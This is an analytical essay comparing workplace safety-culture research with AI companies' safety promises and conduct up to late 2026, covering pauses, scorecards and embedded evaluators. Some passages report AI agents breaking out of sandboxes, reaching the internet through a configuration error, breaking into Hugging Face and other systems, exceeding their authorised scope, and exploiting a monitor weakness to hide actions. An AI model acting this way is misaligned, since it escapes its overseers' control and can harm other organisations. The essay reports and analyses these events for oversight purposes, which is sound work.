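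The supervisors began to talk about safety more often, while those in the comparison groups talked about it as often as before. In the experimental groups, minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs. The extra talk may have caused these changes, but the supervisors also knew that their managers were reading the figures, and they might have checked earplugs more often for that reason alone.

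*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), a systematic review, counts Zohar's experiment as a randomised trial, in which chance decided who got the feedback. It also includes three studies that had comparison groups but no random assignment, among them one by Kines and colleagues on Danish building sites. The researchers coached the foremen of two gangs, gave them feedback every two weeks and compared the two gangs with three others. Over a period of up to 42 weeks, they carried out 1,693 short interviews about conversations between foremen and workers. They also made 22,077 observations of whether site conditions, such as railings and walkways, were correct.

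Before the coaching, the foremen spoke with their workers several times a day, but workers recalled safety coming up only 6–16% of the time. Safety talk then increased about sevenfold in one coached gang, but the change in the other wasn't statistically significant. Site safety improved in both coached gangs, by 7% and 12%, with the largest gains in railings and coverings. Site safety didn't change significantly in the comparison gangs.

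These results suggest that coaching foremen can make a site safer, but it is less clear how. If coaching worked only by increasing talk, the gang without a clear increase in talk shouldn't have improved. Perhaps the coaching reminded its foreman to check the railings, and he fixed them himself. Scores on the climate questionnaire improved in only one gang, on one of seven scales. With only two coached gangs, one unusually keen foreman could have greatly affected the results.

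The method doesn't always work. In a later experiment at six construction sites, researchers coached three safety coordinators and gave them feedback on how often managers and workers discussed safety. After five to six months, neither the amount of safety talk nor the observed level of safety had changed significantly compared with the other three sites. The researchers thought the coordinators might have seen their main job as protecting the budget and timetable. If so, coaching is unlikely to help people who see safety as a distraction from their main job.

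Zohar and Polachek paid more attention to what supervisors said. They randomly assigned supervisors to get two individual feedback sessions or none. For each supervisor, seven to nine workers described their latest conversation with the supervisor, including how much importance he or she had given to safety, productivity and teamwork. According to slides by Zohar (2014), there were 14 groups with feedback and 14 without, and graduate students ran the sessions using bar graphs.

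Zohar and Polachek wanted supervisors to connect safety with the task at hand by mentioning the particular safety rule that mattered for that day's production problem. Many supervisors would instead talk about production and then add a general reminder to be careful.

Workers in the feedback groups later reported a better climate, better teamwork and a lighter workload. Two safety experts also gave these groups higher audit scores, which is the most persuasive result because the experts didn't know which groups had received feedback. Self-reported safe behaviour rose in the comparison groups too. Zohar attributes this to the project's method, presumably because researchers had asked those workers about safety as well. An AI lab that surveyed its staff about safety could likewise see their answers improve before it changed anything else.

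| Experiment | Who got feedback | Did safety talk increase? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar, 2002 | Supervisors and their managers | Yes | Fewer minor injuries, more earplug use |
| Danish building sites, 2010 | Foremen of two gangs | Clearly in one gang | Safer sites in both gangs |
| Zohar and Polachek, 2014 | Supervisors, twice | Yes, with more weight on safety | Better climate and audit scores |
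| Six construction sites | Three safety coordinators | No clear change | No clear change in site safety |

Schwatka and colleagues (2019) describe several Zohar-style studies, including the one on Danish building sites, as having comparable results. But Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, count only a handful of experiments on safety climate, most of them about how supervisors deal with their staff. The systematic review included no studies of attempts to change safety culture as a whole.

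In all four experiments in the table, researchers tried to change how often people discussed safety or what they said about it. They didn't ask anyone to sound more solemn, and a foreman who joked through every conversation about railings could still have counted as a success. Because the experiments didn't vary tone, they can't show what effect it has.

### Rudeness in hospitals

Medical researchers have studied manner more directly. In 2015 Arieh Riskin and colleagues published an experiment with 24 teams from neonatal intensive care units in Israel. Each team of one doctor and two nurses treated a simulated premature baby whose condition suddenly got worse because of a bowel disease. A foreign expert who appeared to be watching told randomly chosen teams that he wasn't impressed by the quality of medicine in Israel and that staff like those he had seen wouldn't last a week in his department.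 The other teams heard neutral remarks.

Judges who didn't know what the expert had said scored videos of the teams from 1 to 5. The insulted teams averaged 2.6 for diagnosis and 2.8 for carrying out procedures, while the other teams averaged 3.2 and 3.3. The insulted teams also shared less information and asked for less help, which seems to explain much of the difference. The expert's remarks had nothing to do with the baby, so staff did worse even though they had lost no relevant information.

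The experiment was small and tested one insult in one simulation. William Cooper and colleagues (2019) studied the records of real operations on 13,653 patients by 202 surgeons at two American academic medical centres. They counted how often co-workers had reported each surgeon for unprofessional behaviour in the three years before an operation. Complications followed 10.7% of operations by surgeons with no reports and 14.1% of those by surgeons with four or more.

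After Cooper's team adjusted for differences between patients, surgeons and operations, the complication rate was about 14% higher for surgeons with one to three reports than for those with none, and about 12% higher for surgeons with four or more. These increases are relative, so a 10% risk would become about 11.4% or 11.2%. The surgeons with the most reports didn't have the worst results, though one might expect them to if bad conduct directly caused complications. The reports covered careless treatment as well as disrespect, so some of these surgeons may simply have been worse at their jobs.

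Riskin's experiment is the better guide for AI labs because it shows one way contempt could do harm. If an engineer who reports an odd test result gets called a doomer in front of her team, she may keep the next one to herself. So may her colleagues, including those who have never thought about extinction. The important question is then whether people feel insulted when they raise a problem, which can happen even in a lab where everyone speaks gravely.

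### Gallows humour

Emergency workers have joked about death for much longer than AI researchers have. In *Gallows Humor in Medicine* (2011), the bioethicist Katie Watson describes doctors who ordered a pizza during a night shift. Someone shot the delivery man outside the hospital, and the doctors tried to save him but couldn't. Afterwards one of them found the pizza box near where he had fallen. They ate the pizza, and another doctor asked how much they should tip him.

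These doctors had just tried as hard as they could to save the patient, but a stranger who heard only the joke could easily think they didn't care whether he lived. Alison Rowe and Cheryl Regehr (2010) reviewed research on humour among police, paramedics and other emergency workers. They describe such jokes as a way to release tension and keep some distance from horrible events. The jokes also bring colleagues closer.

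Gallows humour can accompany distress. Sarah Craun and Michael Bourke (2014) surveyed people who investigate the sexual exploitation of children online. Those who used more gallows humour had more symptoms of secondary traumatic stress, a reaction to other people's trauma, while those who used more light-hearted humour had fewer. The gallows humour may have failed to help, or the most distressed investigators may have needed it most. Either way, the investigators who used it more tended to be more affected by their work, which counts against reading their jokes as indifference.

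These studies are about how staff cope. They don't compare the mistakes of crews that joke with those of crews that don't, so they can't show whether gallows humour is safe.

A joke's effect on safety depends partly on what it makes fun of. A paramedic who jokes about death can still check the oxygen before every shift. If she mocks the colleague who checks it, he may stop, and the next patient could be worse off. Mocking the check is more dangerous, even if the joke about death sounds more shocking. At an AI lab, a remark about spending one's pension before the robots arrive is like the joke about death. A nickname for the evaluation team that suggests they only cause delays is like mocking the oxygen check, and a manager who uses it tells staff something about what she values.

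### Boeing's messages

Boeing's internal messages about the 737 MAX contain both harmless mockery and contempt for safeguards. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing then handed over messages employees had written before the first crash. In one, an employee described the plane as "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys".

That sentence made headlines, but it doesn't describe a particular fault or act, and people in many large organisations insult their management. A less colourful exchange is more revealing because it shows what one employee thought was dangerous. He asked a colleague whether he would put his family on a MAX flown by simulator-trained pilots, and said that he himself wouldn't.

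Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot, was joking about a safeguard when he wrote in 2016 about "jedi-mind tricking" regulators into accepting Boeing's position on pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without extra time in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required it. In both crashes, software called MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

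Even so, the message doesn't establish what Forkner knew, and his joke can't safely be read as a confession. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, but his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept changes to MCAS from him, and a jury heard the evidence and acquitted him in 2022.

A more useful warning came from a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who certified parts of its aircraft on behalf of the American aviation regulator. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes, 39% of those who answered had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These answers were about the company's conduct, and they came from people whose job was to check the planes, two years before the first crash. But they would have been easier to overlook than the remark about clowns, because staff surveys are written in dull language.

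### Columbia and the normalisation of deviance

NASA's messages before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia were mostly sober and polite. During the launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers wanted military equipment to photograph the wing so they could look for damage, but managers didn't pursue their requests. A flight director emailed the crew that the agency had seen the same thing on other flights and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

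Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, had drafted an email that called the decision not to seek pictures wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it he cited the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it, and later explained that he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The posters weren't enough to get Rocha to send the email without a manager who would have welcomed it.

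The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described how an organisation can drift into this position. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the shuttle NASA lost in 1986, she called the process the normalisation of deviance. A part behaves in a way the design doesn't allow. For example, a rubber seal burns a little during launch. Engineers study the problem and find a reason to think the margin is still adequate, and the shuttle returns safely. The next time it happens, they treat it as familiar. Each safe return widens the range of damage that people consider normal, until a flight exposes the part to conditions it can't survive.

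NASA's view of foam loss changed in the same way. Its original requirements didn't allow debris to hit the shuttle, yet the board that investigated Columbia found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. By 2003 managers saw foam loss mainly as a maintenance problem.

In Vaughan's account, the people involved held formal reviews and wrote careful reports, and they weren't mocking the rules or knowingly gambling with lives. Someone who searched their messages for contempt would have found very little, and might have concluded that the shuttle was being managed safely. It would have been better to compare the damage that engineers accepted in one year with what they had accepted a few years earlier. Outsiders could do the same with an AI lab by checking whether behaviour that once stopped a test is now only noted in a report.

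### The messages nobody reads

The public learned that a Boeing employee had called the company's aircraft designers "clowns" because two planes crashed. Congress and prosecutors went through the company's messages, and newspapers printed the worst. Nobody has gone through the messages of aircraft makers whose planes didn't crash. This problem is called hindsight selection. An accident determines which organisations' private messages become public, and knowing about the accident affects how people read them.

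In an invented example, 10 out of 1,000 companies have a disaster, and investigators find contemptuous jokes about safety in the archives of 9 of them. How strong a warning sign the jokes are depends on how common they are at the other 990 companies, whose archives nobody has read. If 80% of those companies have similar jokes, then 792 companies have the jokes and no disaster. A company with such jokes would then have a 9 in 801 chance of disaster, or about 1.1%, which is hardly more than the 1% for companies in general. If only 20% of the other companies had the jokes, the chance would be 9 in 207, or about 4.3%.

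The jokes are therefore either almost worthless as a warning or a sign that the risk has quadrupled, depending on a number that accident investigators don't collect and that is hard to estimate from public records. Even the best-known public archive of office email comes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and American regulators released it because they were investigating the company.

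The Boeing survey has the same weakness. Its 39% figure sounds bad, but it would be more informative alongside answers from people doing the same job at other manufacturers. The problems behind Columbia and Challenger also came to light through disaster. Other engineering programmes may have accepted small departures from their designs for decades without losing anyone, and some of those departures may have been harmless.

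Safety-climate studies are less vulnerable to this problem because researchers survey companies with both good and bad safety records and compare them. The AI lab messages made public through lawsuits and leaks are more like Boeing's. To compare labs more fairly, researchers could sample messages at random from several labs, under the same rules, and have readers judge them without knowing which lab they came from or what happened next.

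### What carries over to AI labs

Injury research depends on having injuries to count. If a factory normally has 50 a year and the number drops to 30 after a change in supervision, that is some evidence that the change helped. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a record of how often they normally occur. Suppose a careless lab had a 2% chance of causing one each year and a careful lab had a 1% chance. The careless lab would still have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 90% for the careful one, so a decade without one would hardly help an outsider tell the two labs apart.

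Counting smaller accidents can even mislead. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had taken its declining personal injury rate as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. But precautions against falls don't stop a tank from overflowing. An AI lab that gets better at blocking rude or illegal answers may likewise have made no progress in controlling a system that can copy itself or break into other computers.

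Near misses could partly fill the gap. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report close calls confidentially to a system run by NASA. AI labs have had a few near misses, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. But the companies largely decide what counts as an incident and how much to publish about it. The result of Beus and colleagues also applies here. Staff who have just been through a frightening incident will probably judge their employer differently, so a survey taken the following week would partly measure their reaction to the incident.

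The observation method used on Danish building sites may be the easiest to copy. Observers counted how many railings were in place, which they could do before anyone fell. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, notes that at least two observation methods have predicted accidents. An auditor at an AI lab could count how many test environments were actually cut off from the internet, or how many long-running agents had working monitors. Researchers don't yet know which of these counts, if any, would predict a catastrophe, but the counts would at least show whether a lab follows its own precautions.

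Research staff also differ from construction crews in ways that matter for the supervisor experiments. A foreman knows what a correct railing looks like, and the worker who ignores him may be the one who falls. Nobody, including lab managers, knows which safeguard would control a much more capable model, and most of the people a mistake would harm don't work at the lab. More frequent reminders to follow the rules would help with known problems, such as a monitor that someone has switched off, but would help much less with a danger the rules don't cover.

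To catch those unknown dangers, a lab depends on researchers who notice something strange and mention it. *See something, say something*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 50,856 participants, linked workers' willingness to speak up about safety to the workers themselves, their leaders and their working environment. Riskin's neonatal teams also had to work out what was wrong before they could treat it, and they did this worse after an insult. A lab manager does more to encourage the next report by thanking a junior researcher for an inconvenient test result, and postponing the next training run to look into it, than by giving a grave speech about extinction.

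## Comparing what companies said with what they did

Outsiders can compare what an AI company promised in public with what it did afterwards, even though they can't inspect safety inside its labs. Economists have made this comparison across hundreds of ordinary companies, enough to find patterns that a handful of AI labs couldn't show.

### Advertised values in other industries

For *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales read the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. About 85% had a section on their culture, and integrity was one of the values they advertised most. Advertising a value was not clearly related to company performance. However, companies tended to be more productive and profitable when employees said in surveys that their managers were honest and that their managers' actions matched their words.

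"Performance" here means business results, and a profitable company may find it easier to be honest with its staff. The surveys covered companies that had applied for a ranking of good workplaces, so the worst employers were probably missing. But the economists probably learned little from advertised values for the same reason that workers learn little from official safety policies, since most companies have them. Anthropic became publicly traded in November 2026, and the economists found that publicly traded companies had more trouble sustaining integrity than private ones.

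Climate promises resemble AI safety promises more closely, because both concern future conduct that competes with profit. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find climate commitments in the annual reports of large companies, and measured cheap talk as the share that lacked specifics. For example, "we aim to shrink our footprint" is cheap talk, but a promise to cut emissions by 30% by a stated year isn't. Companies with more cheap talk had faster growth in emissions and more bad press. Companies that had publicly backed a voluntary disclosure scheme had more cheap talk, while companies that investor groups had singled out for pressure had less. A company that expects to miss a target has a good reason not to name one, so this pattern could appear even if vague wording doesn't cause emissions.

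### Scorecards for AI companies

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores their public record against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

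Apple may have ignored its commitments or kept them without telling anyone. The researchers could use only public information, and the White House had not set up a way to monitor the companies. Many commitments were also so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore mostly reflects how much evidence of good conduct it had made public.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks in which companies set out their own safety promises. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations from the framework and their reasoning, so a company that disagreed could point to the exact judgement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

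Some of the shortfall exists because the field is young and nobody yet knows how to estimate several of these risks. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The biggest gap was in risk governance, which includes risk culture. The median score there was 20%, while a company combining the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. A company can appoint a risk officer without a scientific breakthrough, so these gaps are better evidence of its priorities than a weak method for forecasting catastrophe.

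The study measures written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match practice. They found companies using phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as large as pausing development, often without making clear who had the final say. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives company lawyers a reason to keep such phrases, because a company that only said it "may consider" stopping doesn't break its word by continuing. The fine is also tiny relative to Anthropic's cash, which before its share sale was enough to pay it more than 130,000 times.

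The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents and pauses. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Existential safety was the weakest domain. According to the institute's two-page summary, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for it, DeepMind got a D, and the other six got an F.

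Some of the experts' remarks are about who has the authority to stop work, which matters more for existential risk than a letter grade. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. At DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

The Future of Life Institute's index is a partly circular test of whether companies that warn of grave risks also act carefully, because it has given companies credit for the warnings themselves. In the winter 2025 edition, the evidence for one indicator was the institute's compilation of leaders' statements. The compilation even listed the signature of Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, on the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence. If the companies that gave the gravest warnings got the best grades, that would be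 partly because the warnings raised their grades.

The indicator's direct effect on the overall score is probably small. If it counts for a tenth of one domain, and the six domains count equally, moving a company from an F to an A on it would add about 0.07 to the company's score, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. But the experts choose their own weights, and an expert who has just read a page of sober warnings may grade the company more generously on everything else.

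### Promises and what followed

Scorecards combine dozens of commitments into one number, while the table covers promises and decisions individually. METR, one of the checkers, is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

| Promise or decision | Date | Later conduct, to late November 2026 | Who has checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on aligning superintelligence, over four years | July 2023 | Dissolved the team in May 2024; insiders said it never got that share | No outside auditor; anonymous accounts in the press |
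| Anthropic: pause if safety measures fall behind | September 2023 | Dropped the promise in February 2026 | Anyone can compare the two policies |
| OpenAI: have safeguards during development for models at its "Critical" level | April 2025 | Paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 | OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic: pause riskier training environments | August 2026 | Says the pause lasted several weeks | Anthropic's own account |
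| OpenAI: pause training of its most capable models | September 2026 | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | Press reports |
| Anthropic: give outside evaluators employee-like access | September 2026 | METR's team had begun by 15 October | METR |
| OpenAI: match Anthropic's evaluators | September 2026 | Signed narrower agreements with four groups on 16 November | The four groups |

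In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to alignment over four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it didn't cover computing power acquired later. If the company's total grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total. OpenAI seems to have been unwilling to provide even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the company had repeatedly turned down the alignment team's requests for computing power. OpenAI could still claim to be on course, since the four years don't end until July 2027, and nobody outside the company could contradict it without a breakdown of how it uses its chips.

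Anthropic changed its pause commitment openly. Its first safety framework, from September 2023, said it would pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to make them safe. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The index's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and asked Anthropic to reverse this one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

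Anyone who accepts the argument about less careful rivals has a reason to support Anthropic's decision, and withdrawing a promise in public is better than breaking it in secret. But the promise was valuable because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as stopping became more expensive. This is roughly what one would expect from Patell and Guest's "power shift" problem.

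Anthropic now exposes more of its reasoning to critics by publishing Risk Reports on its models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can therefore argue with Anthropic about whether it has crossed a threshold, but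 what it does after crossing one depends more on its rivals than it did in 2023.

### The embedded evaluators

Amodei called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed that labs let in outside evaluators, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed on its own only to letting in outside evaluators, the one proposal that didn't need anyone else's agreement. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

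Before they followed through, both companies tried to keep significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report on NDTV. Anthropic then became more flexible. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

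Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a lab should evaluate it. Anthropic's own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a lab they assess.

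OpenAI chose four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice but concludes that the terms fall well short of employee-level access. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo has a team of six for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. None of the four will assess whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

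Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That may happen, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. So far, Anthropic has kept its promise for one evaluator, and OpenAI has kept a smaller version of that promise.

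Time on site matters too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI in the summer had six days there, and faced so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers' own report acknowledges the problem.)

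METR's work also shows how little the public may learn from a very well-informed evaluator. Anthropic gave researchers extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project that began before the embedding, but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. Even if he is right, readers have no way to check METR's reasoning.

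The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores for Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, around the time of Amodei's essay. Amodei had asked everyone to slow down together, so this didn't break a promise, but anyone who took the essay to mean that Anthropic itself was slowing down would have been mistaken.

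### Why the labs paused

In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company then isolated untrusted code, tightened network restrictions and extended its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the largest run to 28 August. A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Even if both pauses had stopped all training, they would have stopped it for a total of 25 days, about 7% of a year.

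There are at least four possible reasons for these decisions, and a company could have had several at once.

OpenAI may have been worried already. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised that any model reaching its "Critical" level would need safeguards during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026, it decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Slowing Astra down was roughly what it had promised sixteen months earlier, before it had anything to be embarrassed about. If prior concern is the main reason for such pauses, we would expect labs to sometimes pause over worrying test results that outsiders don't know about, and to keep doing so after news coverage fades.

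If the labs paused out of embarrassment, the pauses would follow headlines and end once attention faded. The dates fit this fairly well, but they would also fit if the labs had learned something from the incidents, so the timing alone isn't enough to establish the motive. OpenAI announced the September pause promptly but waited until 23 October to say that training had resumed on 1 October. A company managing its image might do that, but so might one that wanted to fix software flaws before describing them.

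OpenAI's legal exposure was growing at the same time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth first. The state already had some power over the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) describes how the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they let OpenAI restructure, including a requirement that directors consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions. The lawsuit came too late to cause the summer pauses, but lawyers could have anticipated it. If lawyers drive the company's decisions, its admissions will probably become more guarded, and more of its safety documents may become legally privileged.

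A company might pause training for security reasons even if nobody there believed AI could cause human extinction. If its agents can escape, it has to worry about its own secrets, its customers and other companies the agents might attack. It would pause until it had fixed the flaws and then resume at full speed. This explanation fits OpenAI's September pause best. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The August pause is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI also said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run, and improving security doesn't require such evidence.

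Anthropic's pause is harder to interpret because fewer details are public. The company said in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had by then got into other organisations' systems, so all four explanations could apply here too.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of serious labs and 75% of unserious ones would pause after a public break-in. A pause then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises a 30% chance that the lab is serious to about 34%. Suppose also that 40% of serious labs but only 5% of unserious ones would delay a product because of a test result that outsiders knew nothing about. Such a delay has a ratio of 8 and raises the same 30% chance to 77%.

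The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this second case. Reuters, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had failed in internal tests to stay reliably within its authorised scope. The delay was real, but OpenAI decided on it days after another escape, when public attention was high, and it was much shorter than the original headline might have led people to expect. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also extended its monitoring and tightened its filters.

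OpenAI's conduct earlier in the year counts somewhat against the idea that it was already concerned before the pauses. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI's fixes also went unverified in October, after the pauses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups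 hadn't verified this. A company whose main worry was a model escaping control would have a strong reason to want such fixes checked before it resumed training.

### Do the gravest speakers act most carefully?

The index allows a rough comparison. The descriptions of how leaders talk come from its winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and the grades come from the summer 2026 edition.

| Company | How its leaders talk about extreme risk | Overall grade | Existential safety |
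|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Regularly and gravely | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Sometimes, and less gravely by 2025 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders regularly, Google's not | C | D |
| Meta | Rarely, and often to dismiss it | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rarely | D- | F |
| xAI | Musk often, the company itself not | F | F |
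| DeepSeek | Founder almost never, some staff lately | F | F |
| Mistral | Play it down or dismiss it | F | F |

The top-ranked companies support the idea that those who talk gravely about the risk also take more care, but the lower-ranked ones don't. Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Peng Zhang signed a call to ban superintelligence while his company had no published safety framework. Meta ranks fourth, although its leaders have mocked the idea of extinction. But its grade was only a D+, and the reviewers criticised it for suppressing dissent, so its rank is little evidence that companies that mock the risk are careful.

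Nine companies are too few to settle whether what companies say is related to what they do. With nine, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and with only the five best-known Western labs it must reach about 0.88. Across other workplaces, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its injuries was about 0.39 in size. Researchers would need roughly 50 AI labs to have a good chance of detecting a link that strong, and there are far fewer frontier labs than that.

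Size and age could also explain the pattern among the companies with the best grades. These companies have been operating for years and can afford safety teams, policy staff and long reports. They also give more interviews. A small lab whose leaders started talking about risk the way Amodei does would still lack the staff to run his company's evaluations.

Anthropic's first place in both the institute's index and the study by Stelling and colleagues is only slightly stronger evidence than first place in one, because both sets of reviewers read its safety framework and were partly grading the same document. OpenAI's first place on the White House commitments also depends on what it publishes. A company that writes thorough reports will do well on all three scorecards, regardless of how it trains its models.

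Comparing each company with its own past avoids some of these problems, because size and history differ less from one year to the next than they do between companies. Anthropic's chief executive spoke more forcefully about risk from 2025 onwards. Over the same period, his company withdrew its pause commitment, sped up its research and gave outsiders far more access. Those changes are mixed, so even a clear change in tone did not come with a clear change in conduct.

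### What an outsider can check

Companies can easily manipulate a single measure once they know people are watching it. The measures below are still useful, especially if outsiders set the definitions before seeing the figures.

| What to check | How a company could game it |
|---|---|
| Share of computing power that goes to safety research | Count work on product reliability as safety |
| Releases and training runs it delayed after a safety test | Announce an early date it never expected to meet, then "delay" |
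| Changes between versions of its safety framework | Write vaguely from the start, so that nothing needs weakening |
| Whether evaluators can interview staff in private and publish without approval | Choose friendly evaluators, narrow the scope or label documents as privileged |
| Whether outsiders have verified its fixes | Offer up the easy fixes and call the hard ones confidential |
| Time between an incident and its disclosure | Define "incident" narrowly, or start the clock late |
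| Its position on specific safety bills | Support them in public and leave the opposition to a trade association |
| Staff answers on whether managers' actions match their words | Run the survey in-house after the critics have left |

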